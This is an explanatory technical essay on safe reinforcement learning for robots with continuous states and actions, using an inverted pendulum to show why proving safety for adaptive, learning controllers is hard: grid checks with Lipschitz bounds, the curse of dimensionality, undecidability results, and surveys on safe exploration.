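# Safe reinforcement learning for robots with continuous states and actions, and whether adaptive controllers can be verified

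## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and learns to choose the actions that score well. When the machine is a robot, some errors cause physical damage. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of robotics and control engineering that tries to keep errors within stated limits, both while the robot is learning and afterwards. It overlaps with adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves to machinery their designers do not fully know. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces that field's seven-decade history.

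Most research robots that use reinforcement learning train in simulation, and engineers then copy the finished controller to the hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns on the hardware itself. It has four legs, weighs 1.2 kg, and starts with no gait but learns to walk in about an hour. The robot spends its first four minutes making random movements with one of the two learning algorithms tested. With the other, simpler algorithm, it was walking at 2 to 4 cm per second after about an hour in each of five trials.

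The hour of training wears down the robot and can break it. A leg broke during one trial, and the experimenters repaired it within ten minutes and continued. The feet wore into holes until the team fitted rubbery socks, and dust from the wooden floor built up and changed the friction. Lupu and colleagues cut the random phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly because random actions can damage the robot, but they protect it mainly with oversized motors and joint limits that prevent the legs from hitting each other. This mechanical protection is sensible for a small robot in a circle of 30 cm radius, but a heavy arm working beside a person needs other safeguards.

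Before a robot starts learning, its designer can prove facts that hold whatever it tries, such as that its legs cannot collide with each other. After learning stops, an analyst can freeze the controller and study it. Proving anything about the robot's behaviour is harder while it is still learning, because good behaviour at one point does not guarantee good behaviour ten minutes later. Lupu and colleagues saw occasional runs in which a robot that had learned to walk dropped to almost no progress and later recovered, and they do not know why.

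### States, actions and the closed loop

The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at a given moment, the action is the command it receives, and the policy is the rule that picks the action from the state. The Open Ant's policy takes 24 numbers as input: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, six readings of the body's rotation and acceleration, and two numbers for the direction of the goal. Strictly speaking, these are observations, because the state also includes things no sensor measures, such as wear on the feet. The action is a set of eight target positions, one for each joint. All the numbers vary continuously within their ranges, so the robot has infinitely many possible states and actions.

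The reward is the score. For the Open Ant it is

$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the robot's position on the floor and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is an arrow of length one in the wanted direction. In words, the reward is the distance covered in that direction since the last step. The formula contains no term for broken legs or hot motors. A learner that maximises it will avoid damage only so far as damage slows the robot down.

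A dynamics model predicts the next state. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the standard form, which in slightly different letters is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $d_k$ a disturbance such as a push or a slippery patch, $f$ the dynamics and $\pi$ the policy. Substituting the policy for the action in the dynamics gives the closed loop, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), d_k)$. Safety is a property of the closed loop, so the same policy can be safe on a rubber floor and unsafe on a dusty one.

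Many reinforcement learning algorithms are "model-free", meaning they improve the policy directly from experience without writing down $f$. In their overview of what each family of methods can guarantee, Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for this one. A proof therefore needs a model from another source, and that model may be wrong. Lupu and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and ran ten of them on the real robot. All ten walked in roughly the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the hardware. In earlier attempts, the learner had found a gait of rapid foot-jittering that scored very well in the simulator but could not move the physical robot, so a proof about that gait in the simulator would not have applied to the robot.

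### The running example: an inverted pendulum

Twenty-four dimensions are too many to reason about by hand. An inverted pendulum has two. It is a rigid rod with a weight at the top and a motor at the pivot below, and left alone it falls over. The state is the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular speed $\omega$. The action is the motor's torque $u$, which cannot exceed 5 newton-metres (N·m) either way. With a weight of 1 kg on a light rod 1 m long, and no friction, Newton's law gives

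$$\dot\omega = 9.81\sin\theta + u + d,$$

where $d$ is any outside push. A computer reads the state and sets a new torque every 0.02 seconds. The safety requirement is that the rod stays within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of upright. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no particular machine.

At the edge of the permitted range gravity pulls with 4.70 N·m, so the motor can just hold the rod there. It cannot necessarily stop a rod that arrives moving. Suppose the rod passes through upright at speed $\omega_0$ and the motor opposes it with full torque. An energy balance gives the largest speed from which the rod still stops at the limit:

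$$\tfrac{1}{2}\omega_0^2 = \int_0^{0.5} (5 - 9.81\sin\theta)\,d\theta \approx 1.30,$$

which means $\omega_0 \approx 1.61$ radians per second. At an angle of 0.4 the largest speed is only 0.38. A pendulum at 0.4 radians and moving outward at 0.5 radians per second therefore satisfies the requirement now and will break it shortly, whatever the controller does.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that meeting a constraint at one instant does not imply safety. A proof of safety needs an invariant set, a region of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions, both functions of the state, are the usual tools for proving invariance. A learning robot therefore cannot safely explore until it touches the limit and then back off, because by then it has already gone too far.

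### Verification, validation, testing and certification

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, define verification informally as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements, and they count testing as one way of doing it. Guarantees depend on a narrower sense of the word, a proof that a model of the system meets a formally stated requirement. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish formal verification, which aims at a proof covering all executions, from falsification, which searches for an execution that breaks the requirement. Falsification finds bugs well, but failing to find one does not guarantee that the system meets the requirement.

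Testing also takes longer when the requirement is stricter, which makes proof appealing. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of highway driving. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without an accident, or about 340 years of continuous driving by one car.

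A correct proof can still fail to protect the user if its assumptions or requirements are wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives a verification theorem the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". For the pendulum, $\varphi$ includes a weight of 1 kg. If the real weight is 1.2 kg, gravity exerts a torque of 5.64 N·m at the limit, the motor cannot hold the rod beyond about 25 degrees, and a correct theorem about the lighter pendulum offers no protection. Checking whether the requirements $\psi$ are the right ones is called validation. The paper sums up verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?" Its example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much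 dirt as possible, which dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and stresses that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. The body usually relies on standards, in which experts set out how to show compliance. A proof may be part of the evidence, but an assessor may accept a system without one or reject a system that has one. Many autonomous systems are never independently assessed. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 developers reported that their system had been certified, and some of those had used an internal standard. The sample is small, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

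### What an adaptive controller adds

So far the policy $\pi$ has been a fixed rule. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while in use. Suppose the pendulum's controller does not know the weight $m$ and works with an estimate $\hat m$:

$$u = -9.81\,\hat m\sin\theta - k_1\theta - k_2\omega.$$

The first term cancels the gravity that the controller expects, and the other two, with positive constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, push the rod back towards upright and damp its motion. As the rod moves, the controller compares the motion with its prediction and revises $\hat m$. A proof for $\hat m = 1$ covers only the controller that uses that value, and the robot is running a different controller after the first revision.

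A full description of the closed loop now has three changing numbers, $\theta$, $\omega$ and $\hat m$, and includes the rule that updates $\hat m$. A proof has to cover either every value the estimate can reach or the update rule itself. That looks manageable for one unknown weight, but the simpler of the Open Ant's two learning algorithms stores what it has learned in a table of size $2^{25}$, about 34 million.

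Engineers can avoid the problem by using a controller that doesn't adapt. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes robust control as finding one controller that copes with every disturbance in a set fixed in advance, then leaving it unchanged. Such a controller is cautious because it must prepare for a 1.2 kg weight even when the real one is 1 kg. Brunke and colleagues also distinguish learning online, during operation, from learning offline, where the robot records data and the update happens between runs. Offline learning leaves time to redo a proof before the robot moves again, while an online learner may revise its parameters many times a second. Leahy and colleagues accept that verification of systems that learn has to address their behavior as they evolve, as well as at first deployment.

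### Three strengths of guarantee

"Safe" can mean different things in this literature, and much confusion comes from comparing results whose safety guarantees differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues sort these guarantees into three levels, all defined using a constraint function $c$ that must not exceed zero. For the pendulum, $c = |\theta| - 0.5$.

The strongest level, which they call "constraint satisfaction guaranteed", requires

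$$c(x_k, u_k, d_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k = 0, \dots, N.$$

This is a hard guarantee over a run of $N$ steps. The definition does not limit the disturbance, but in practice a proof needs a limit, so robust control assumes that all disturbances lie in a known bounded set. For the pendulum, if outside pushes never exceed 0.2 N·m, the motor has at least 4.8 N·m left to counter gravity's 4.70 N·m and can hold the rod at the limit. The largest recoverable speed at upright falls from 1.61 to 1.55. If pushes can reach 0.3 N·m, the motor is no longer guaranteed to hold the rod at the limit, and the region where safety can be guaranteed shrinks. If the pushes are unbounded, a motor of limited strength can offer no hard guarantee.

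The middle level, "constraint satisfaction with probability $p$", requires $\Pr(c(x_k, u_k, d_k) \le 0) \ge p$ at every step. A 20-second run of the pendulum has 1,000 steps, so $p = 0.99$ permits an average of ten violating steps per run. Adding up the risks of each step, an engineer would need $p = 0.99999$ to be 99% sure that a whole run has no violations. A paper that reports "99% safe" may mean 99% per step or 99% per run.

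At the weakest level safety is only "encouraged". One version lets the constraint slip and adds a penalty to the learner's objective when it does. Another, common in reinforcement learning, limits the expected total of a safety cost over the run:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} c(x_k, u_k, d_k)\Big] \le B.$$

Suppose the cost is 1 for each step the pendulum spends past its limit and 0 otherwise. A budget of $B = 5$ then allows a controller that breaks the limit for five steps in every run. A very tight budget does limit the probability of a violation. With $B = 0.01$, at most one run in a hundred can contain a violation, since any such run costs at least 1. But limiting violations to one run in a hundred does not guarantee that a controller meets this budget, because one that falls in one run in a hundred and stays down for 500 steps has an expected cost of 5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement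 Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable cost can imply a probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

The level of safety a method reaches depends mostly on what its designers knew beforehand. In Brunke and colleagues' review, methods that begin with a model of the robot and learn the rest typically reach the hard or the probabilistic level, while methods that usually begin without a model mostly encourage safety without guaranteeing it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, because they require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. It finds soft constraints adequate for exploration in simulation. They are not adequate for a robot learning on its own hardware if its first fall can injure someone.

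### How the question entered AI safety

Control engineers had worked on self-adjusting machines for decades before people who were worried about advanced AI took an interest. A 2015 article by Russell and colleagues, the basis for an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures, connects the two concerns. They observe that ordinary software runs on a fixed, known machine, so its correctness has a definite meaning. AI systems, and especially robots, operate in environments that their designers only partly know. This is a reason to let the system learn, but learning makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers bounds, they write, but mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even there the bounds require prohibitive amounts of data. They call adaptive control theory highly relevant but add that it "also faces the same difficulties".

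The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, included the same passage in its longer agenda, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The agenda also suggests that confidence in large AI systems may come more from software engineering methods and standards than from formal proof.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, had a slightly more hopeful tone. It gives adaptive control its own entry under verification, presents the field as a step towards the AI systems that the document covers, and suggests that existing work on verifying adaptive controllers may inform the verification of more sophisticated learners. All of these documents list problems and offer no proofs. The two judgements are compatible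 because an adaptive controller for the pendulum has one unknown number in an equation that its designer trusts, whereas a robot that learns to walk from nothing may have no trusted equation. Under machine learning components, Mallah also describes the harder task: verification must account for future changes to the learner as new data arrives, a challenge he calls "underexplored".

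## Why continuous states and actions are harder to certify

### A robot with a finite list of states

Suppose the pendulum could take only ten angles, ten speeds and ten torques. It would have 100 states and 1,000 state-action pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all, and its policy would be a table with one row per state. To find the safe states, the computer starts with the full list and deletes every state from which all ten torques lead out of the permitted range. It then deletes any state from which no torque leads to a remaining state, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to delete. The procedure must stop, since every pass but the last removes at least one state. The remaining states form an invariant set, as long as the controller picks torques that keep the pendulum within them.

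Formal verification developed around discrete models like this. As Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates it. Their example is an agent in a small office building that must keep returning to two offices and never enter the conference room while it is occupied.

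Unlike the finite pendulum, the real one has infinitely many states, and dividing them into cells can put safe and unsafe states in the same cell. Ten intervals of angle across the permitted range and ten of speed between −2 and 2 give cells 0.1 radians wide and 0.4 radians per second tall. Consider the cell that covers angles from 0.3 to 0.4 and outward speeds from 0.4 to 0.8. A rod at 0.3 radians moving outward at 0.5 can still stop in time, because the largest recoverable speed there is 0.69, but a rod at 0.4 radians with the same speed cannot. A checker that gives each cell a single label must therefore label this one unsafe. A finer grid makes the cells smaller, but some cells along the boundary still contain both safe and unsafe states.

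### Counting the combinations

Finer grids are practical for a pendulum, but for most robots even a coarse grid has too many points to check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, gives the example of an arm with seven joints that keeps a ball bouncing on a paddle. Its state consists of 20 numbers: seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, and the ball's position and velocity in three directions. Its action is seven motor commands. With ten levels for each number, there are $10^{27}$ state-action pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 32 billion years. Even that grid would be coarse, since a joint that turns through half a circle would move in steps of 18 degrees.

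Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. It limits theoretical guarantees about learning as well as exhaustive checks. Kober and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning algorithms have performance guarantees whose requirements grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But the number of states is itself exponential in the number of dimensions, so the requirements still grow exponentially with dimension. A guarantee that needed just one trial per state-action pair would require $10^{27}$ trials for the arm.

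Engineers can shrink the problem by giving part of it to a lower-level controller. The learner might choose where the paddle should go and leave the joint commands to conventional software. Kober and colleagues warn that, in their experience, hiding parts of the state and action inside an embedded controller has severely limited the robot's dynamic capabilities. Any proof must also assume that the lower-level controller behaves as the learner's model predicts.

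Even a finite state space can be too large to check state by state. The board game Go has about $10^{170}$ states, and Landers and Doryab (2023) use this figure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* to show why learners cannot store a value for every state. A model checker could not list all of those states either.

### What happens between the grid points

Continuity does make certification harder, because a finite check of a continuous space leaves gaps. Suppose $g(x)$ must be negative at every state $x$ in some region. For example, $g$ could be the change in a Lyapunov function over one step, which must be negative for the pendulum to settle. Even if a computer evaluates $g$ at a million grid points and finds it negative at all of them, $g$ could still be positive somewhere in between.

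A bound on how fast $g$ can change closes the gap. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that $|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ for any two states, and suppose every state lies within a distance $r$ of some grid point $x_i$. Then

$$g(x) \le g(x_i) + L r,$$

and if $g(x_i) < -Lr$ at every grid point, $g$ is negative everywhere. A finite number of evaluations has proved a statement about infinitely many states.

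The price depends on $L$ and on the margin by which the requirement holds. Take $L = 5$ and suppose $g$ is a little below −0.01 throughout the region. The radius can then be $r = 0.01/5 = 0.002$. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each grid point covers a cell 0.004 wide, and the interval from −1 to 1 needs 500 of them. The box $[-1,1]^n$ needs $500^n$:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time at a billion points a second |
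|---|---|---|
| 2 (the pendulum) | 250,000 | under a millisecond |
| 6 | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | six months |
| 8 | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 124,000 years |

The number of points also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance and the same $L$, the corners of a cell are farther from its centre, so each axis needs about $\sqrt{n}$ times as many points. In six dimensions, this multiplies the total by 216.

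*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) applies this check to contraction metrics, which measure distance in a way that makes neighbouring paths of a system draw together. The check is sound, so passing it proves that the metric meets the requirement. It is incomplete, because it can reject a metric that meets the requirement everywhere, but by a margin of less than $Lr$. A failed check may therefore mean that the system is faulty, that the grid is too coarse or that the estimate of $L$ is too high. The last two problems can be fixed without changing the system.

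For a controlled robot, $L$ also depends on the policy. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, work out the constant for the change in a Lyapunov function $v$ over one step. Moving the state by a distance $r$ changes the action by at most $L_\pi r$, where $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, so state and action together move by at most $(1+L_\pi)r$. The next state then moves by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)r$, and $v$ at the next state by at most $L_v$ times that. The value of $v$ at the starting state can also change, by $L_v r$. Adding the two gives

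$$L = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

With $L_v = L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 4$, $L = 6$. A policy that reacts ten times as sharply ($L_\pi = 40$) has $L = 42$, so the grid needs seven times as many points along every axis, which is 49 times as many in total for the pendulum and about 118,000 times as many in six dimensions. Limiting how abruptly a policy can react therefore reduces the computation needed to verify it, but may also reduce its performance.

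Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum and concede that the grid suffers from the curse of dimensionality. For larger systems they suggest an adaptive grid, with small cells only where the margin is thin. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar approach called branch and bound. The computer bounds the quantity being checked over a large box and splits the box only if the bound is inconclusive. This saves a great deal of computation where the margin is wide, but the margin vanishes at the resting point. A Lyapunov function is at its minimum there and cannot fall further, so it barely falls nearby, and no grid is fine enough to verify the decrease all the way in. This method follows the usual practice of leaving a small ball around the resting point out of the check. The proof then shows only that the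 pendulum gets close to upright, and the last stretch needs a separate argument.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces the regular grid with randomly drawn states, which leaves a small chance of error. The number of samples its theorem requires still grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

All these methods need a finite $L$, which the dynamics of a collision may not have. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) considers a model that agrees with the true dynamics to within $\varepsilon$ at every state-action pair tried so far. If both are $L$-Lipschitz and every pair in the region is within $\rho$ of one already tried, the model's error anywhere in the region is at most $\varepsilon + 2L\rho$, because the true dynamics and the model can each change by at most $L\rho$ over that distance. In the worked example, the model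 leaves out a wall and is wrong by 4.2 there. The bound rules out an error of that size only if $L$ is at most 1.80. The motion changes abruptly at the wall, so the true dynamics are not Lipschitz and the bound does not apply. A legged robot has the same problem whenever a foot strikes the floor.

### Choosing an action and approximating the values

Many learning algorithms estimate a value for each action in each state, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, and then pick the action with the highest value. With eleven allowed torques the pendulum's controller compares eleven numbers. With a continuous range it has to find the maximum of a function, and as Kober and colleagues point out, that is an optimisation problem in its own right. If the function has several peaks, a quick search may stop at the wrong one. The paddling arm has seven action dimensions, so even ten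 levels apiece give ten million candidates to compare for each decision. A theorem that assumes the robot takes the best action then says little about a robot that takes the best action its search found in the time available. (Components that screen actions for safety meet the same divide between listing and optimising.)

Discretising the actions creates another problem. Holding the rod still at 0.4 radians takes 3.82 N·m. If the motor can apply only whole-number torques, 4 N·m pushes the rod slowly inward and 3 N·m lets it fall outward, so the controller must keep switching between them. This may well keep the rod within limits, but a proof has to cover the switching. Many robot learning algorithms avoid the search over actions by storing the policy directly and improving it a little at a time. Kober and colleagues consider this approach better suited to robots, though it usually finds only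 a local optimum.

No table can store a value for every point of a continuum, so learning algorithms fit a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. Kober and colleagues write that most theoretical guarantees no longer hold for this approximation. Unlike an update to one row of a table, an update to a shared parameter also changes the values of states that the robot has not visited.

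A system with two states is enough to show the damage. Let the learner represent the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$, with a single parameter $w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is $w = 0$. Suppose the learner keeps seeing the transition from A to B and never updates at B. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (the weight given to value one step later), the standard update is

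$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

Every update moves $w$ away from zero. If it starts at 1, it passes 2,000 within 100 updates. With a table, the updates would have moved A's value towards nine tenths of B's and stopped there. This example is finite, so the guarantee can fail without continuity. Continuity matters because it forces a robot's designer to approximate.

Some theoretical guarantees still hold under approximation. Kober and colleagues mention limited convergence results for approximators that are linear in their parameters, and a policy-search method with some of the strongest guarantees then known, though the computation it needs grows with the square of the time horizon. For other methods, they describe a feedback loop in which a small change in the policy causes a large change in the estimated values, which then causes a large change in the policy. Such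 a jump can be dangerous on a physical robot.

According to Kober and colleagues, the largest local error determines the quality of the policy, so a small average error does not guarantee a good one. A standard bound also depends on the largest error. If the estimated values are within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal values at every state, then acting on them loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98, nearly 200 times the error. Applying the bound requires knowing the error at the worst state, which may be one the robot has never visited, such as a steep lean at high speed.

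An analyst can fix a trained network's weights and check its behavior over a whole region of inputs. In the common ReLU networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so an exact checker may have to consider both cases for every unit, up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ units. Landers and Doryab add that a controller runs its network again at every step. Checking $t$ consecutive decisions is therefore like checking one network with $tn$ units, and the worst case rises to $2^{tn}$. The network that Berkenkamp and colleagues trained for their pendulum has 64 hidden units, so ten decisions, a fifth of a second at the running example's rate, give a worst case of $2^{640}$. Practical tools rarely reach the worst case, and approximate methods avoid it by overestimating the set of possible outputs, but this exponential growth explains why proofs about long runs are scarce.

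### Questions that no algorithm can settle

The obstacles so far have been about limited resources, but for some continuous systems no amount of computation can guarantee an exact answer. The standard result concerns hybrid automata, models that combine a finite set of modes with variables that change continuously. A walking leg, for example, follows one set of equations in the air and another on the ground. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998, first presented in 1995) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. The problem is undecidable even for automata with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still.

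The proof constructs an automaton that simulates a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine halts. Each counter can grow without limit, but a real variable between 0 and 1 can store any count $k$ as the value $1/2^k$, provided that every digit is exact.

Henzinger and colleagues also found large classes of systems with real-valued variables that are decidable, so continuous variables alone do not make a system undecidable. In one class, each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits. For example, a tank's water level might rise by 1 to 3 cm per second with the valve in one position and fall by 2 to 4 cm per second with it in the other. If each variable is reset whenever its rate limits change, and the model never compares variables with different rate limits, an algorithm can always decide which states are reachable, using memory polynomial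 in the size of the system's description.

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) starts from the fact that no physical robot can compute with exact real values. One example is the claim that the pendulum stays within its limit for every start in a given box, every constant push up to 0.2 N·m and every moment of the first ten seconds. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest value of $0.5 - |\theta|$ over all those cases. The claim is true if $\alpha$ is above zero. A computer can calculate $\alpha$ to any chosen precision, but if $\alpha$ is exactly zero, no finite number of digits will show whether it is positive.

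Gao and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\delta$. Their algorithm computes $\alpha$ to within about $\delta/4$ and compares the result with $\delta/2$. If the result is larger, $\alpha$ must be positive and the claim is true. If it is smaller, $\alpha$ must be less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the user learns either that the pendulum is safe or that some run comes within 0.001 radians of the limit or passes it. An engineer would want to redesign a controller with such a small margin anyway, so the weaker answer is almost as useful in practice.

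The theorem covers any claim built from computable functions, including sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations, as long as every variable is bounded. Removing either the bounds or the tolerance makes the general problem undecidable again. The theorem doesn't directly cover "the rod never falls", because that claim has no bound on time. It can cover the condition that makes a set invariant, which concerns a single step from a bounded region, but someone still has to propose the set.

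*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver built on this result that also produces proofs of its answers. Although $\delta$-problems are decidable, even the simplest class is NP-complete when sines and exponentials are allowed, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *SCORE* (2026) compared ways of certifying the region from which a system settles, and the techniques that paired neural networks with solvers of dReal's general type timed out on systems with more than two dimensions.

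### Time also comes in steps

The pendulum moves continuously, but its controller reads the state only every 0.02 seconds. As with grid points, a proof about the readings must also cover what happens between them. Within the permitted range, gravity and the motor together accelerate the rod by at most about 9.7 radians per second squared. If two successive readings are within the limit, the angle between them can exceed the larger one by at most $9.7 \times 0.02^2/8 \approx 0.0005$ radians. Keeping the readings below 0.4995 radians therefore keeps the angle within the 0.5-radian limit at all times. With readings every 0.2 seconds, the required margin would be about 0.05 radians, a tenth of the distance from upright to the limit.

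Stability proofs also limit the step. *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022) derives a condition which, without random noise, becomes

$$\text{time step} < \frac{\nu}{2\,L_J L_f \bar f},$$

where $\nu$ is the rate at which the Lyapunov-like function must fall, $L_J$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of that function and of the dynamics, and $\bar f$ is the fastest the state can change. For the pendulum $L_f$ and $\bar f$ are both a little under 10. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $L_J = 2$, chosen for illustration, the step must be shorter than about 1.3 milliseconds. A controller running at 0.02 seconds might balance the rod perfectly well and still fall outside this theorem.

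Shorter steps make other parts of the proof harder. One second of motion now takes about 770 decisions instead of 50, and each decision adds a copy of the network to an exact check. The Lyapunov function also decreases less in each step, but the constant that Berkenkamp and colleagues derived stays at or above $L_v$ however short the step is. Halving the step therefore roughly doubles the number of grid points needed along each axis, unless the analyst finds a sharper bound.

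### Where continuity is not to blame

Linear systems are as continuous as any, and certifying them is routine. If the rod stays near upright, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$, and with the control law $u = -k_1\theta - k_2\omega$ the motion follows

$$\dot\omega = (9.81 - k_1)\,\theta - k_2\,\omega.$$

In continuous time this system settles from every starting state exactly when $k_1 > 9.81$ and $k_2 > 0$, so two inequalities cover infinitely many states without a grid. High dimension adds little difficulty for linear systems, because the corresponding test computes the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the dimension. *SCORE* also reports that its own method, which gives statistical rather than exact guarantees, handled a system with 500 dimensions, but that system was linear, and an eigenvalue calculation would have determined its stability directly.

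The linear proof fails when the motor reaches its torque limit. With $k_1 = 20$, the controller computes a torque of 8 N·m for a rod at rest at 0.4 radians, but the motor can supply only 5 N·m. Beyond 0.25 radians, the equation no longer describes the system.

Smoothness can make a continuous system easier to check than a finite one. In a Lipschitz system, checking one state also limits how nearby states can behave, whereas in an arbitrary finite table each entry has to be checked separately, so finding a single bad entry among a million may take a million checks. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that their kind of safe learning is impossible without some smoothness assumption. To extend its safe region, a robot has to assess states it has not visited, and in a discontinuous system a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour.

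Other obstacles appear even in tiny finite systems. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They ask when a learner can be guaranteed, with high probability, to find a nearly optimal policy within a number of trials fixed in advance, whatever the environment. They prove that this is possible only for goals that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, which includes "stay upright for 1,000 steps" but not "always stay upright".

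Their counterexample has three states and two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing, while the other leads to a bad state with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing. The learner does not know which is which, and until it sees a transition it can only guess. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ it needs at least

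$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta = 0.1$ that is about 1,600 trials if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. As the learner does not know $p$, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough.

The result concerns learning in an unknown environment. A model checker given the transition probabilities would solve the three-state problem immediately. Yang and colleagues list ways around the result, including goals with a time limit and prior knowledge of the smallest transition probability. A robot's designer would have to supply that knowledge, for example by guaranteeing that no hazard is rarer than some stated rate, which is hard to do.

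Partial observation can make a finite problem continuous. Kober and colleagues note that very different states can look alike to a robot's sensors, so the robot must track how likely each of them is. If a robot could be in either of two identical corridors, the probability that it is in the first can be any number between 0 and 1. The robot must base its decisions on that continuous value, even though the building has a finite number of places.

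### Separating the causes

The pendulum is continuous and nonlinear, with two dimensions and a known equation. Where the requirement holds with a margin of 0.01, a grid of 250,000 points is enough to prove it in moments. A linear pendulum would not need a grid, while a nonlinear system with four more dimensions would take months to check. Finite problems grow just as badly, as the game of Go shows. Verification therefore takes so long mainly because of the combination of dimension and nonlinearity.

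Continuity on its own has a narrower effect. The states cannot all be listed, so any finite check must assume something about what happens between the points checked, and must leave a margin. If a system is too close to the boundary between meeting and violating its requirement, the check is inconclusive or gives only the $\delta$-tolerant result. This is a minor limitation for a known, smooth, low-dimensional system.

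Unknown dynamics are a bigger obstacle, because the grid argument needs both the values of $g$ at the grid points and the constant $L$. The analyst can no longer calculate $g$ at a grid point, and measuring it means sending the robot there, possibly into a state from which it cannot recover. The analyst must also guess $L$. For polynomial systems, Preciado computes a valid bound from the coefficients. For a robot known only through its data, the steepest change observed is only a lower limit on $L$, since a steeper one may lie between two measurements. A proof that uses too small an $L$ is wrong, and the error is not visible in the proof.

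## What surveys of robot learning and model learning say about safe exploration

When the dynamics are unknown, the robot has to collect the data that a proof would use, and some of the most informative data come from states in which it could break. Three early surveys of robot learning dealt with this problem. *Model Learning for Robot Control* (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters, 2011) reviews ways of learning a dynamics model from measurements. Kober and colleagues (2013) review reinforcement learning on physical robots, and *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) concentrates on algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly. Jan Peters co-wrote all three, so their agreement counts for less than three independent judgements would. All three are also narrative reviews, which draw on wide reading and their authors' own experiments but do not pool results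 across studies.

### Data never cover the whole state space

According to Nguyen-Tuong and Peters, the data must cover a large region of the state space but can never cover all of it. A robot has infinitely many states and can take only finitely many measurements. The practical problem is collecting varied data without breaking anything. Engineers often add small random movements to the motor commands, or compute test movements that are as informative as possible within limits on each joint's angle, speed and acceleration.

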